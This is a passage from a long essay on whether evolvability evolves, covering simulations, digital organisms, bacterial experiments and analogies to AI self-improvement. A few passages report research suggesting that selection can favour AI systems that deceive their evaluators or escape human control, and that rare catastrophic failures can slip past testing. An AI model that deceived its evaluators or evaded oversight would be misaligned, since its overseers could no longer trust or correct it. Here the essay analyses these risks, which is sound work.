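Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated populations of 2,048 that kept the two fittest individuals each generation. Fitness grew roughly as tⁿ, where *t* is time and *n* is the number of meta-parameters, and in the self-referential version it grew exponentially. These results are simulated rather than proved, but they are unsurprising given the table. The acceleration comes from the update rule, so selection only has to find a positive value for the highest parameter. The model therefore shows that selection on present fitness can make use of a self-amplifying learning rule, but it doesn't explain where such a rule would come from.

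Lu and colleagues proved a theorem about when selection favours the higher parameters. Suppose one individual's xₙ is raised by a small amount δ and everything else stays the same, including all future noise. The increase moves down one level per generation and reaches fitness after *n* generations. Until then, exactly the same individuals survive. After that, each of this individual's surviving descendants is fitter by δ, while no other individual's fitness changes. Its descendants therefore hold at least as many of the *k* surviving places as they would have without the increase. With some probability, the extra δ also lifts one of them past a rival into the top *k*, so the expected number of descendants rises.

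If only the top individual survives, this argument fails for every parameter from x₂ upwards. After one round of selection, the whole population descends from a single individual, so by the time the extra δ reaches fitness, it benefits everyone equally or no one. Keeping two individuals is enough to make selection favour the higher parameters, because two lineages can then coexist long enough for the difference to affect fitness. The theorem does not establish how strong this effect is, but two survivors were enough in the simulations.

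The practical lesson is to keep more than the current best version. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a framework for AI agents that keeps a varied pool of versions and lets the system revise its own search strategy, but the code that makes those revisions stays fixed.

Extra levels don't always help. Lu and colleagues also evolved populations to predict the next value of a changing quantity, with these average errors:

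| Quantity to predict | One meta-parameter | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.00037 | 0.0094 | 0.050 |
| t² | 7.5 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| sin(t) | 0.0010 | 0.00094 | 0.012 |
| sin(t sin(t)) | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Adding a third meta-parameter nearly halved the error on the most irregular series, but on the straight line the error was over 100 times larger with three meta-parameters than with one. A straight line has a constant slope, which x₁ can represent by itself, so the higher parameters probably added only noise.

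### What the toy worlds leave out

In both versions of Numeric Fitness World, fitness has no maximum, and a step of a given size is worth the same at any fitness. Real populations run out of improvements, and theory then predicts lower mutation rates, as *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations* notes. Frans and Witkowski saw this in their world of squares when they stopped changing the squares' values. The population evolved to vary as little as possible, and its genomes got stuck in low-fitness areas when moved to the harder world.

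Harmful changes also do unrealistically little damage in these worlds. They are no more common than helpful ones, and a bad offspring takes up only one of many places. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, studied a case where harmful changes do more damage, using digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Populations with a fixed mutation rate adapted best in the long run at about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. When the rate could evolve, it ended up orders of magnitude lower, whether it started above or below the best value. In direct competition, organisms that never mutated drove those with the best long-term rate extinct within 40 generations in all 50 trials.

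Clune and colleagues suspected that the cause was fitness valleys, where a lineage has to get worse before it can get better. They built a simpler model with valleys they could control. With no valley or a narrow one, the mutation rate evolved to be nearly optimal. With wide valleys, the optimal rate was higher but the evolved rate was lower, because harmful mutations reduced a lineage's fitness long before a beneficial one appeared.

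Numeric Fitness World has no valleys, so it is the kind of world in which selection for evolvability works best. AI development probably has some valleys. For example, a new search routine might lower an agent's score until someone adjusts the rest of the code to work with it.

### Selection, learning and search

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways for a population to adjust to a new environment. Individuals choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. Action *a* succeeds with probability *p*, and individuals who choose the wrong action leave no offspring. A lineage whose members all choose the same action will eventually die out. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which a fraction *p* of the members choose *a*.

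If a fraction *f* choose *a* instead, the lineage grows more slowly. Lo and Zhao call the loss growth regret and show that it equals

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero when *f* equals *p*. If *p* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.4, growth regret is 0.081, so the lineage grows about 8% less per generation than the best lineage. Near the optimum, halving the gap between *f* and *p* cuts the regret to about a quarter.

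In Lo and Zhao's main example, *p* suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new optimal behavior, and the rest still have the old one.

- **Darwinian:** Behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the rare, well-adapted lineage spreads. Reducing regret to 1% of its initial value takes about 145 generations.
- **Lamarckian:** The badly adapted lineage also learns, closing 10% of its remaining gap each generation, and its offspring inherit what it has learned. This takes about 22 generations.
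- **Agent-directed:** Before learning, the lineage generates one or more variants of its behaviour, and an evaluator keeps the best. With a single variant that closes up to half the gap, this takes about 6 generations.

Most of the Darwinian delay is the time the rare lineage needs to become common. Starting from a share of 1 in 10,000, with an 8% growth advantage, it takes roughly 114 generations to reach half the population. The model has no mutation, so Darwinian adaptation would never happen if nobody had the right behaviour at the start. This biases the comparison somewhat against Darwinian evolution. Lamarckian adaptation is faster in the long run only if learning closes enough of the gap per generation, which is more than about 8% in this example.

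Generating more variants always speeds up adaptation, but how much it helps depends on the problem's difficulty. Lo and Zhao measure difficulty by ρ, the largest fraction of the remaining gap that one variant can close. The table, calculated from their formulas, gives the typical share of the gap that remains after one round of search.

| Variants per generation | Easy problem (ρ = 1) | Harder problem (ρ = 0.5) |
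|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 74% |
| 10 | 5% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 50.5% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% |

The contribution of search to the long-run rate of adaptation grows without limit on the easiest problems, roughly as 2 ln *n* for *n* variants, but on harder ones it cannot exceed −2 ln(1 − ρ), however much computing power the system uses. As an example of search that puts speed ahead of cost, Lo and Zhao cite the roughly 10,000 AI agents that OpenAI ran at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The agents reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours.

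A system that must limit its use of resources should search less on harder problems. If each variant takes a tenth of the resources of a round of learning, three variants per generation uses the fewest resources in the example with ρ = 0.5.

Agent-directed adaptation is fast, but it doesn't compound. With one variant per generation, about 66% of the gap typically remains after each generation, so it shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.13, then 0.09, then 0.06. Each gain is smaller than the last, so improvement saturates. The system can choose how many variants to try, but the effectiveness of its learning and ρ are both fixed in the model. The rate could keep rising only if improvements raised one of those two numbers.

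### Search towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao's basic model also assumes that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator can tell which is closest to the optimum. Lo and Zhao then drop this assumption by giving the evaluator the wrong target. Search and learning move the lineage towards that target exactly as fast as they would have moved it towards the right one, so progress looks perfect by the evaluator's measure. Adding more variants makes the lineage reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

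Suppose the optimum is 0.6 but the evaluator aims for 0.55. The agent-directed lineage gets close to 0.55 within several generations and stays there, losing about 0.5% of its growth every generation. Natural selection still depends on actual reproduction, so a lineage with the right behaviour eventually takes over, but its advantage is so small that, starting from 1 in 10,000, it needs about 1,800 generations to reach half the population. A smaller error in the target does less harm but takes selection longer to correct.

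In the model, the correction happens only if a well-adapted lineage has survived. If a developer had deleted every version that the evaluator ranked lower, no such lineage would be left to take over.

### How AI development differs from evolution

Biological mutations are mostly small and random, but an AI system could design a successor that has little in common with it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this as a branching tree of programs, each with its own probabilities of designing various successors. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans give its descendants. Average fitness need not rise in this model and can even fall towards zero, since nothing prevents programs from designing worse successors. But if fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of copies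 of itself, fitness converges on the highest value among reachable programs. Developers do something similar to this copying when they keep the old version of a system in case the new one is worse.

Deliberate design weakens the biological objection that most mutations are harmful, because a designer can try to fix a known fault. But it doesn't remove fitness valleys, or problems on which even the best attempt makes little progress. It also doesn't guarantee that the designer gets better at designing.

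AI systems can also pass on what they have learned. *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots* illustrates this with a robot that learns to control its body. Its offspring start with the controller it was born with in a Darwinian system, and with the controller it ended up with in a Lamarckian one. Successive AI models can likewise inherit trained weights. Inheriting what was learned removes the long wait for a rare, well-adapted lineage to spread. But successors also inherit mistakes, and inheriting a better controller does not by itself improve how a robot learns to control its body.

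Useful components can also move between lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from distantly related bacteria. Copying weakens the competition seen between beneficial mutations in asexual populations, because one system can acquire improvements that arose separately. But it also creates the same problem for modifiers as recombination does. If everyone copies a useful piece of code but not the improver that wrote it, the code's success doesn't help the improver spread. Developers can avoid this by recording which improver produced each component.

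The largest departure from biology is that developers can deliberately judge a system by its descendants, and so keep a mediocre agent whose successors turn out well. This matters because, in Harris's model, a program's long-run success depends on what he calls the lineage exponent, the average growth factor of all its descendants over many generations. Suppose two lineages start at equal size. If one doubles every generation while the other stays the same size for ten generations and then triples every generation, the second falls to about 0.1% of the population but is in the majority by generation 28. Harris's equations let a lineage recover from any share, however small, whereas a developer who keeps only the 100 most successful versions would probably have discarded the second lineage.

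A developer can deliberately judge AI systems by their descendants, which answers the objection about foresight and much of Lynch's objection about small populations. With ten candidates, the developer can keep the best improver, however small its advantage, if tests can detect it. But if two versions each pass about half of their tests, it takes around 20,000 tests of each to tell a true difference of one percentage point from chance. To compare two improvers this way, the developer has to build their successors and test those. The amount of testing the developer can do therefore replaces the drift barrier as the limit on selection.

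Deliberate selection is also only as good as its evaluator. Harris finds that if an AI's fitness depends on both real capability and success at deceiving its evaluators, evolution selects for both. As a remedy, Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment. Lo and Zhao's argument implies that an objective measure of the wrong thing would still misdirect the system.

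### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels (2026) use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two scenarios in their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces. In a breeder scenario, humans choose the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

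Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry about both. Animal breeders mostly select for traits such as milk yield, which don't help an animal escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could also make a system better at deceiving people and escaping their control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that chess computers have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. He also argues that many users who select AI systems for their own purposes are still breeders, as medieval farmers were, even if some of those purposes are bad.

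The chess example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program can only choose moves, while AI agents write and run code. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, raise a different objection, that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the failure.

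The two scenarios also differ in how strongly they would favour evolvability. A breeder who wants a better improver can test for one. In an ecosystem, nobody deliberately evaluates descendants, so the objection about foresight applies again. Systems might still adapt quickly by designing their successors and passing on what they had learned, but a better improver would spread only by hitchhiking with the improvements it produced. Free copying of components would tend to separate the improver from those improvements, much as sex separates a mutator from its beneficial mutations.

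## Simulated populations of programs and gene networks

In Numeric Fitness World, each genome contains a number that sets how much its offspring vary. Most variation in real organisms depends instead on how an organism's parts work together, so the same mutation can improve one organism and ruin another. Simulations that mutate working programs, circuits or gene networks capture some of this.

### Digital organisms

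Digital organisms are self-copying programs, like those in Clune and colleagues' study of mutation rates. They compete for a limited number of places in a virtual world, and those that copy themselves faster displace the others. Copying errors supply the mutations. In Avida, a widely used platform, the genome is a list of simple instructions that must include a working loop to copy the list into an offspring. Organisms that also compute logic functions receive more processing time and so reproduce faster. Computing AND takes at least nine instructions in the right order, so a single mutation can easily destroy this ability but rarely creates it.

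Avida can run for 30,000 generations, which would take about 12 years with bacteria that divide six or seven times a day. The software records every mutation, so researchers can trace the most successful organism's ancestry back to the start. They can also rerun evolution with one setting changed, or build every possible mutant of an organism and test it.

### Two routes to evolvability

Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, evolved Avida organisms in a world that switched between two states. Each state rewarded three logic tasks with extra processing time and penalised the three that the other state rewarded. Organisms couldn't sense which state they were in, so a lineage could adapt to a switch only by mutating.

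Each world had room for 22,500 organisms, and about one offspring in ten carried a mutation. Two regimes never changed, and three switched between A and B every 3, 30 or 300 generations on average. A random regime switched about every 30 generations to one of 64 combinations of rewards and penalties. Each regime had 20 populations.

After 30,000 generations, Kumawat and colleagues took the most common genome in each population and made all of its single and double mutants, more than three million per genome. They then counted the mutants that were perfectly adapted to the opposite state.

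| Regime | Median number of mutants adapted to the opposite state |
|---|---|
| Always A | 1 |
| Always B | 0 |
| A and B, switching every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| A and B, switching every 30 generations | about 45,800 |
| Random, changing every 30 generations | 16 |

When the environment switched every 30 generations, about 1.5% of mutants were suited to the opposite state. The random regime changed just as often but produced almost no such mutants, so the effect depended on the same states recurring. When the environment switched every 3 generations, lineages couldn't adapt fast enough and were poorly adapted most of the time.

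Kumawat and colleagues attribute the result to lineages moving close to the border between two sets of genomes. One set contains the many genomes that can perform the tasks A rewards, and the other is the equivalent set for B. A lineage deep inside A's set is many mutations away from B's, while one near the border needs only one or two. Each switch favours lineages that can cross quickly, so after many switches the survivors are mostly near the border. In the 30-generation regime, the lineages that led to the final winners typically adapted within a third of a generation of a switch, compared with about two generations in the 300-generation regime. That is so fast that a suitable mutant must often have been alive when the switch happened.

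In another set of experiments, offspring inherited their parent's mutation rate with a small random change. Starting from 1,000 mutations per million instructions copied, the rate fell to about 7 per million in the always-A world. In the 30-generation regime it ended at 900 per million, about 125 times higher. Kumawat and colleagues describe this as the evolution of higher mutation rates, but in these populations the rate only stayed high. It did rise in populations that started at 100 per million, but only to about 190. Because the final rate still depended so much on the starting rate, the populations had probably not settled on a best rate.

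The researchers then moved the evolved organisms to a world with 127 new tasks. When the mutation rate had been fixed throughout, organisms from all six regimes did about equally well, so having many mutants suited to A or B did not help. When the rate had evolved, organisms from the 30-generation regime acquired about 42 of the new tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor and 18 for organisms from the 3-generation regime.

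To test whether mutation rates caused this difference, Kumawat and colleagues swapped them. Giving the evolved rates to organisms from the fixed-rate experiments reproduced the difference, and returning organisms with evolved rates to the original rate removed it. The swap is the most convincing part of the study because it separates two kinds of evolvability that arose together: fast recovery on old tasks, which came from the genome's position near a border, and progress on new tasks, which came from the mutation rate.

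### Goals that share parts

The 127 new tasks were designed to be unlike the old ones, but many new problems combine parts of old ones. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) reported in *Varying environments can speed up evolution* that simulated evolution can reach a goal much sooner if the goal changes during the run. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) asked in *Facilitated Variation* whether changing the goal also prepares a population for goals it has never encountered.

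Parter and colleagues evolved four-input, one-output circuits made of simple logic gates. One goal was to output true if the first two inputs differed or the last two differed. Every 20 generations the goal changed slightly, for example to outputting true if the first two inputs matched or the last two differed. The goals shared a structure, with one part for each pair of inputs and a third part that combined the results. Control populations had a single goal throughout.

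When the goal changed, circuits from varying-goal populations often adapted within a generation, through one or two mutations. Fixed-goal circuits needed about a dozen times as many generations. This comparison mostly tests memory, since only the varying-goal circuits had evolved under the new goal before. Parter and colleagues therefore mixed the two kinds of circuit equally and gave them a goal that was new to both. Varying-goal circuits took over in about 75% of runs when the goal recombined familiar parts, and in about 70% when one part was new. When the goal was a random function, each kind took over in about half the runs.

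The result was weaker for RNA molecules selected for their folded shape. Molecules from populations with varying goals won about 68% of runs with recombined parts but had no significant advantage when one part was new.

The varying-goal circuits had evolved a separate module for each part of the goal, and changes at a few positions in the genome could switch a module from one function to another. Mutations in one module affected the others only about a quarter as much as in fixed-goal circuits. But modular circuits usually need more gates. When the goal stopped changing and selection slightly favoured small circuits, the capacity for useful variation, which had taken thousands of generations to evolve, fell sharply within a few tens of generations. An AI improver tuned for a long time against one unchanging test might lose its versatility in the same way.

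Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) report in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that, for populations starting from random circuits, the speed-up from varying goals grows with the difficulty of the goal. The speed-up scales roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed to reach the goal when it is fixed. A goal that takes 100 times as long as another when fixed therefore takes only about four times as long when the goals vary.

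Their model shows how changing goals can speed up evolution. In its simplest form, the evolving structure contains two numbers, *a* and *b*, where *b* is the strength of a connection between modules. One goal requires *a* + *b* = 1, the other requires *a* − *b* = 1, and larger numbers slightly reduce fitness. With only the first goal, evolution quickly reaches the line *a* + *b* = 1, then moves slowly along it towards the fittest point, where both numbers are ½. This second stage is slow because fitness is nearly the same all along the line. When the goals alternate, each pulls the structure towards its own line, and it soon reaches the one point that satisfies both, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, where the modules are no longer connected.

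Under the model's equations, this final approach is about 100 times faster if the cost parameter is 0.01 and the goals alternate rapidly. But every point on the first line already meets the first goal. The two-number version therefore explains why varying the goals makes the structure settle sooner, but not why it speeds up solving hard problems.

### Changes in no particular pattern

Varying the goal between unrelated functions usually left the circuits unable to adapt quickly to any of them, but simpler simulated organisms can become more evolvable even when the environment changes at random. *Evolution of Evolvability in a Developmental Model* (Draghi and Wagner, 2008) represents an organism's two genes as arrows on a plane. The arrows are laid end to end, and the coordinates of the point they reach are the organism's two traits. Mutations often change an arrow's length but seldom its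 direction. Most offspring therefore vary along a single line if both arrows point the same way, but can vary in any direction if the arrows are at right angles.

Every 1,000 generations, the optimum (the best combination of traits) moved to a random place. Over a million generations, the typical angle between the arrows was about 59°, compared with the 45° expected by chance. It was 64–67° when the optimum moved along only one trait at a time. When the optimum never moved, the angle didn't evolve.

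Wide angles persisted mainly because populations that had them were hard to displace. Draghi and Wagner placed single mutants in populations of 99 equally fit residents. A mutant with arrows at right angles displaced the residents 6.1% of the time if their arrows were parallel, but only 1.2% of the time if their arrows were also at right angles. The mutant's own angle mattered much less, since a mutant with parallel arrows displaced residents with parallel arrows 4.2% of the time. Populations with wide angles soon reach a new optimum by changing the lengths of their arrows, and then a mutation that changes an arrow's direction is usually harmful.

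Sexual reproduction did not remove the advantage of wide angles, although it largely removes the advantage of mutators. Recombination can separate a mutator from a beneficial mutation without reducing that mutation's value. In this model, the benefit of a change in length depends on the arrow's direction, so selection favours keeping the two together. *Environmental Noise, Genetic Diversity and the Evolution of Evolvability and Robustness* (Steiner, 2012) simulated networks of ten genes and found that evolvability evolved more strongly in sexual populations than in asexual ones.

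These results weaken the argument that sexual species can't be selected for evolvability, at least where evolvability depends on how genes interact. They are weaker evidence against Lynch's objection about small populations. The simulated populations had only 600 and 250 members, but mutation rates were so high that dozens of new mutations arose in a handful of genes every generation. Few real animal populations of that size would have nearly as many new mutations in so few genes.

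### Rugged landscapes

Biologists often picture fitness as height in a landscape where each point is a genome and neighbouring points differ by one mutation. Selection moves populations uphill. A smooth landscape has a single hill, so any uphill route leads to the top. A rugged landscape has many hills with valleys between them. Avida's landscape is rugged because the instructions in a program depend on one another.

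In this landscape, Clune and colleagues saw mutation rates evolve to far below the best fixed rate of about 4.6 per genome. After 15,000 generations, populations with the best fixed rate had an average fitness of about 10¹⁴ times their ancestor's, compared with less than 10⁵ times for populations whose rates could evolve.

The best mutation rate, 4.6, gave the highest fitness only after about generation 230. The lowest rate led for the first 50 generations, and a rate of 2.2 led from then until 4.6 overtook it.

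Clune and colleagues confirmed that this wait was the cause by removing it. In a simplified landscape with a wide valley, they had lineages with the best mutation rate compete with lineages with a quarter of that rate. The best rate took over in 149 of 250 runs and the lower rate in 24, while the rest were undecided after 300 generations. When a single organism with the best rate started on the far side of the valley, the best rate took over in 242 runs and the lower rate in none.

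The decline also reinforces itself, because a lower mutation rate lengthens the wait for a beneficial mutation, which gives even lower rates more time to spread. Engineers had seen the same problem in evolutionary computing, where programs that adjusted their own mutation rates did well on toy problems and badly on complex ones. Clune and colleagues infer that a high fixed rate will often work better on complex problems. If AI development is similar, a system that tunes its own search by short-term results could come to explore too little, and developers might do better to choose some of its search settings themselves.

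Kumawat and colleagues contrast their results with those of Clune and colleagues, arguing that moderate environmental change allows evolution to optimise mutation rates. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the rate that Kumawat and colleagues call high works out at 0.09 mutations per genome, about a fiftieth of the best rate that Clune and colleagues found with genomes of the same length (100 instructions). The best rates may differ between the studies because the tasks and population sizes did. But Kumawat and colleagues compared their evolved rate with the one that produced the most mutants suited to the opposite state, which need not be the best for long-term adaptation. Clune and colleagues also tried changing environments in Avida, and mutation rates still ended up too low. Together the studies suggest that a changing environment can keep mutation rates from collapsing, without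 necessarily bringing them near the long-term optimum.

### Evolvability without pressure to adapt

Lehman and Stanley supported their by-product explanation of evolvability with a series of simulated models. As an illustration, suppose half of all lineages change by 1 unit per generation and the other half by 3, each time in a random direction. After 100 generations, the slow lineages are typically about 10 units from where they started and the fast ones about 30. More than 99% of the lineages beyond 30 units are fast, though only half of all lineages are. Someone who sampled one organism of each form would conclude that evolution had favoured evolvability.

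The share of fast lineages rises only once they begin to fill empty niches. Lehman and Stanley's result means that an increase in evolvability isn't enough to show that selection favoured it, so experiments need a baseline for what would happen by chance, such as the 45° in Draghi and Wagner's model. Lehman and Stanley's argument is also about the variety of new forms, whether or not they are useful.

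### How general the results are

Most of these experiments used only a few environments. Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025), in *The variability of evolvability*, tried 105 pairs. Each organism was a row of cells controlled by a network of genes, and its fitness depended on how closely the cells' pattern matched a target. The two targets in each pair were generated by the same rule from different starting rows. Switching between targets led to higher peak fitness than keeping either one constant for some pairs, and to lower peak fitness for others. Adapting to one target sometimes left a population worse off on the other than a random start would have.

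Petak and colleagues examined 15 pairs of targets in detail. Populations got better at producing useful mutants after a switch in only two of them. In two others, networks evolved that could produce either target without mutating, by responding to the starting row, and some could also handle new starting rows. Periodic bursts of random mutations helped more reliably than switching targets, raising fitness in 13 of the 15 cases. Environmental change therefore does not generally increase evolvability, even when the environments are related.

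Related environments help in several models, though. Steiner found that evolvability emerged more readily when each environment resembled the one before than when conditions were constant or changed at random. In *Guided evolution of in silico microbial populations in complex environments*, Mozhayskiy and Tagkopoulos (2012) found that simulated microbes evolved faster through a sequence of increasingly complex environments.

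The best rate of environmental change is less clear. In Avida, switching the environment every 30 generations worked far better than switching every 300, whereas Parter and colleagues found that rates spanning several orders of magnitude worked for circuits and RNA. The environment has to stay the same long enough for a lineage to adapt, but not so long that the lineage loses its readiness for the next change, and this length of time depends on the organism.

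None of these experiments shows compounding. Once a population can adapt to a switch within a generation, it has almost no room to respond faster, so its gains level off. The 127 new tasks left more room for improvement, but Kumawat and colleagues held mutation rates fixed in that test, so the rates could not rise further.

Simulations also can't show how often the right conditions occur outside a computer. The organisms in Kumawat and colleagues' study reproduced asexually and could not sense their surroundings, and the penalties ruled out generalists that might have done well in both states. Parter and colleagues chose goals with shared parts because they think natural environments are structured that way, which is plausible but still an assumption. Their theory predicts that organisms living in constant conditions should become less evolvable than relatives whose environment keeps changing,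 and biologists could test this.

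## Laboratory evolution of bacteria and proteins

Laboratory bacteria mutate on their own, whereas in a simulation the programmer decides what mutations do. Bacteria also reproduce so quickly that researchers can follow thousands of generations. Researchers can freeze a sample, revive it years later and repeat the same stretch of evolution to see whether it turns out the same way.

### Selection on whole lineages

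Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, made the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolve back and forth between two forms. In a tube of still broth, one form overproduces cellulose and builds a mat at the surface. The mat favours mutants that live in it without making cellulose. These mutants use up the oxygen in the broth, which in turn favours new mat-builders at the surface.

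Each lineage began with a single mat-building genotype. After six days, the researchers spread a diluted sample on a plate and looked for colonies that did not build mats. If they found one, they used it to start a fresh tube, and three days later they looked for mat-builders again. Because a single colony founded each tube, the next form had to arise through new mutations. If a lineage had no colony of the required form, it counted as extinct, and the researchers replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

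The three-year experiment had four metapopulations, each made up of eight competing lineages. One metapopulation died out at the 48th switch. In two others, a lineage with a broken DNA repair gene took over, and mutation rates across the genome rose about 300-fold and 350-fold. These lineages were mutators of the kind modifier theory describes.

In the fourth metapopulation, the overall mutation rate stayed the same, but one gene came to mutate about 10,000 times faster than before. As mutations in this gene became the usual way to switch, the share of lineages that went extinct at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. At these rates, a lineage's chance of surviving ten switches in a row rises from about 5% to about 35%.

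### How the gene became a switch

The gene, *pflu0185*, encodes an enzyme that breaks down a signalling molecule that turns on cellulose production. Cells become mat-builders if the enzyme stops working and can switch back if it starts working again. Many mutations can disable a gene, but some do irreparable damage, and lineages that switched through those mutations tended to die out.

Near its start, the gene contains the DNA sequence GGTGCCC followed by another GGTG. While a cell copies its DNA, the two strands can separate and rejoin in the wrong place, with the first GGTG of one strand paired to the second GGTG of the other. The new copy of the gene can then contain GGTGCCC twice in a row. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so the seven extra letters cause the cell to misread everything after them, and the enzyme no longer works.

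This kind of damage is easy to undo. Another slip can remove the extra copy, which restores the original gene. A slip can also add two more copies, bringing the total to 21 extra letters, or seven groups of three, so the rest of the gene is readable again. Longer repeats also slip more often. Cells with the first duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as cells that had switched through any other mutation.

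| Genotype | Rate of reading-frame mutations in the gene |
|---|---|
| Original strain | 1 |
| Ancestor of the winning lineages, with no extra copy | 3 |
| One extra copy | about 450 |
| Five extra copies | more than 10,000 |

The rate had tripled before the winning lineages gained any extra copies. By then, the gene and the DNA just upstream of it had acquired 24 mutations, each of which had switched the bacteria from one form to the other. Some turned the bacteria into mat-builders by weakening the enzyme. Others made the gene more active, so the cell produced enough of the weakened enzyme to switch back. Over many switches, the gene's activity rose 30-fold. More active genes are more prone to slips, so the first duplication became more likely.

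This history removes much of the objection about foresight, because each of the 24 mutations spread by immediately helping the cell that carried it. Different ways of switching were equally good for a cell, but some made the next switch easier for its lineage and others made it impossible.

### Faster switches

Lineages that gained several extra copies kept returning to one copy. Barnett and colleagues suspected that extreme mutation rates weren't necessary because the tubes held so many bacteria for so long. They therefore started 32 lineages from a genotype with one extra copy, cut the population size to a thirtieth and allowed only 24 hours for each switch.

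Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these died out at the next switch. Lineages that had instead gained copies took over. After ten switches, the surviving lineages had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as 16. The gene's mutation rate could therefore evolve to suit a faster schedule.

Fast switching also had a benefit the researchers had not expected. In the six-day phase, 21% of switches through the repeat came with another mutation elsewhere in the genome, compared with 6% of other switches. A cell that switches early leaves its descendants more time to acquire further improvements before the next transfer. In one lineage, two of these additional mutations together made mat-builders about 40% fitter. Other additional mutations had no measurable effect, or helped one form and harmed the other.

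### Why replacement was essential

Without replacement, a group of eight lineages that each fail at 26% of switches would typically die out after eight or nine switches, long before the winning lineages' last common ancestor appeared at switch 41. Barnett and colleagues conclude from the family trees that all four metapopulations would have died out early if successful lineages had not replaced failed ones. Replacement also allowed a good lineage to multiply, so that its descendants could compete and improve further.

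Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their selection regime was contrived. A lineage died out if it lacked the required form at the time of selection, however well its cells grew, and the single-colony transfers prevented it from carrying both forms forward. The researchers judged each lineage by its descendants, as breeders do. They suggest that disease-causing bacteria face similar conditions when they must repeatedly evade a host's immune system. The rapidly mutating gene evolved in only one of four metapopulations, while broken DNA repair evolved in two, so the more sophisticated solution was probably not the easiest to evolve.

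### How less fit bacteria won

Selection for evolvability can also happen without anyone arranging it. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a common ancestor and kept them in the same low-sugar broth, freezing samples every 500 generations. In *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population* (2011), Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived four strains from one population's generation-500 sample, frozen when several lineages were still competing. Two strains came from the lineage that later took over and two from lineages that later died out.

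All four strains were 13–23% fitter than the original ancestor, but the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. At that disadvantage, the winners would have disappeared in about 350 more generations. They won either by luck or because they had better prospects for further improvement.

To find out which, Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each strain and let all 40 evolve under the original conditions for 883 generations, roughly as long as the winners and losers had coexisted in the first run. The first beneficial mutations to spread raised fitness by 1.8 percentage points more in the winners' descendants than in the losers', which still left the winners' descendants about 4.5% behind. By generation 883, they were 2.1% ahead on average. Some of the losers' descendants beat some of the winners', so the original outcome was likely but not inevitable.

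The result came at least partly from a gene called *topA*, which affects how tightly DNA is coiled and so influences the activity of many other genes. Both the winners and the losers had a beneficial mutation in *topA*, but the two mutations changed different, neighbouring amino acids and affected later evolution differently. A higher mutation rate does not explain the result, because four sequenced descendants of the winners had gained 16 new mutations in total and four descendants of the losers had gained 15.

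One mutation in another regulatory gene, *spoT*, raised fitness by about 9% in the original ancestor. It raised fitness just as much alongside the winners' version of *topA*, but gave little or no benefit alongside the losers' version. In the replays, *spoT* mutations appeared in 6 of the winners' 20 populations and in none of the losers'. Because the winners' other 14 populations lacked one, Woods and colleagues think interactions between other genes also contributed.

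With respect to *spoT*, the winners were no more evolvable than their ancestor. They had kept an opportunity to improve that the losers had lost while making faster early progress. This is still second-order selection, but it preserved evolvability rather than increasing it.

The study covers one event in one of the 12 populations. Akst's article in *The Scientist*, "Evolvability, observed", quotes Michael Desai, a biologist not involved in the study, asking how common such interactions are. The laboratory conditions were unusually constant, and the populations were very large. Ferrare and Good's theory predicts that a less fit but more evolvable lineage has the best chance of succeeding in large asexual populations.

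### Whether evolvability compounded

Wiser and colleagues (2013) found that the fitness of the populations in Lenski's experiment rose ever more slowly over 50,000 generations. If the populations had kept getting better at improving, their fitness should have risen faster and faster. A power law, which has no upper limit, fitted the data best. With values close to the paper's estimates, fitness relative to the ancestor after *t* generations is about (0.005*t* + 1) raised to the power 0.095.

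By this formula, fitness rises by about 45% of the ancestor's level in the first 10,000 generations, but by about 3% of that level between generations 50,000 and 60,000. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) checked the prediction for the later period with more than 1,100 new measurements. The power law again fitted better than a curve that levels off at a maximum. The populations kept improving, but more and more slowly, with no sign of compounding.

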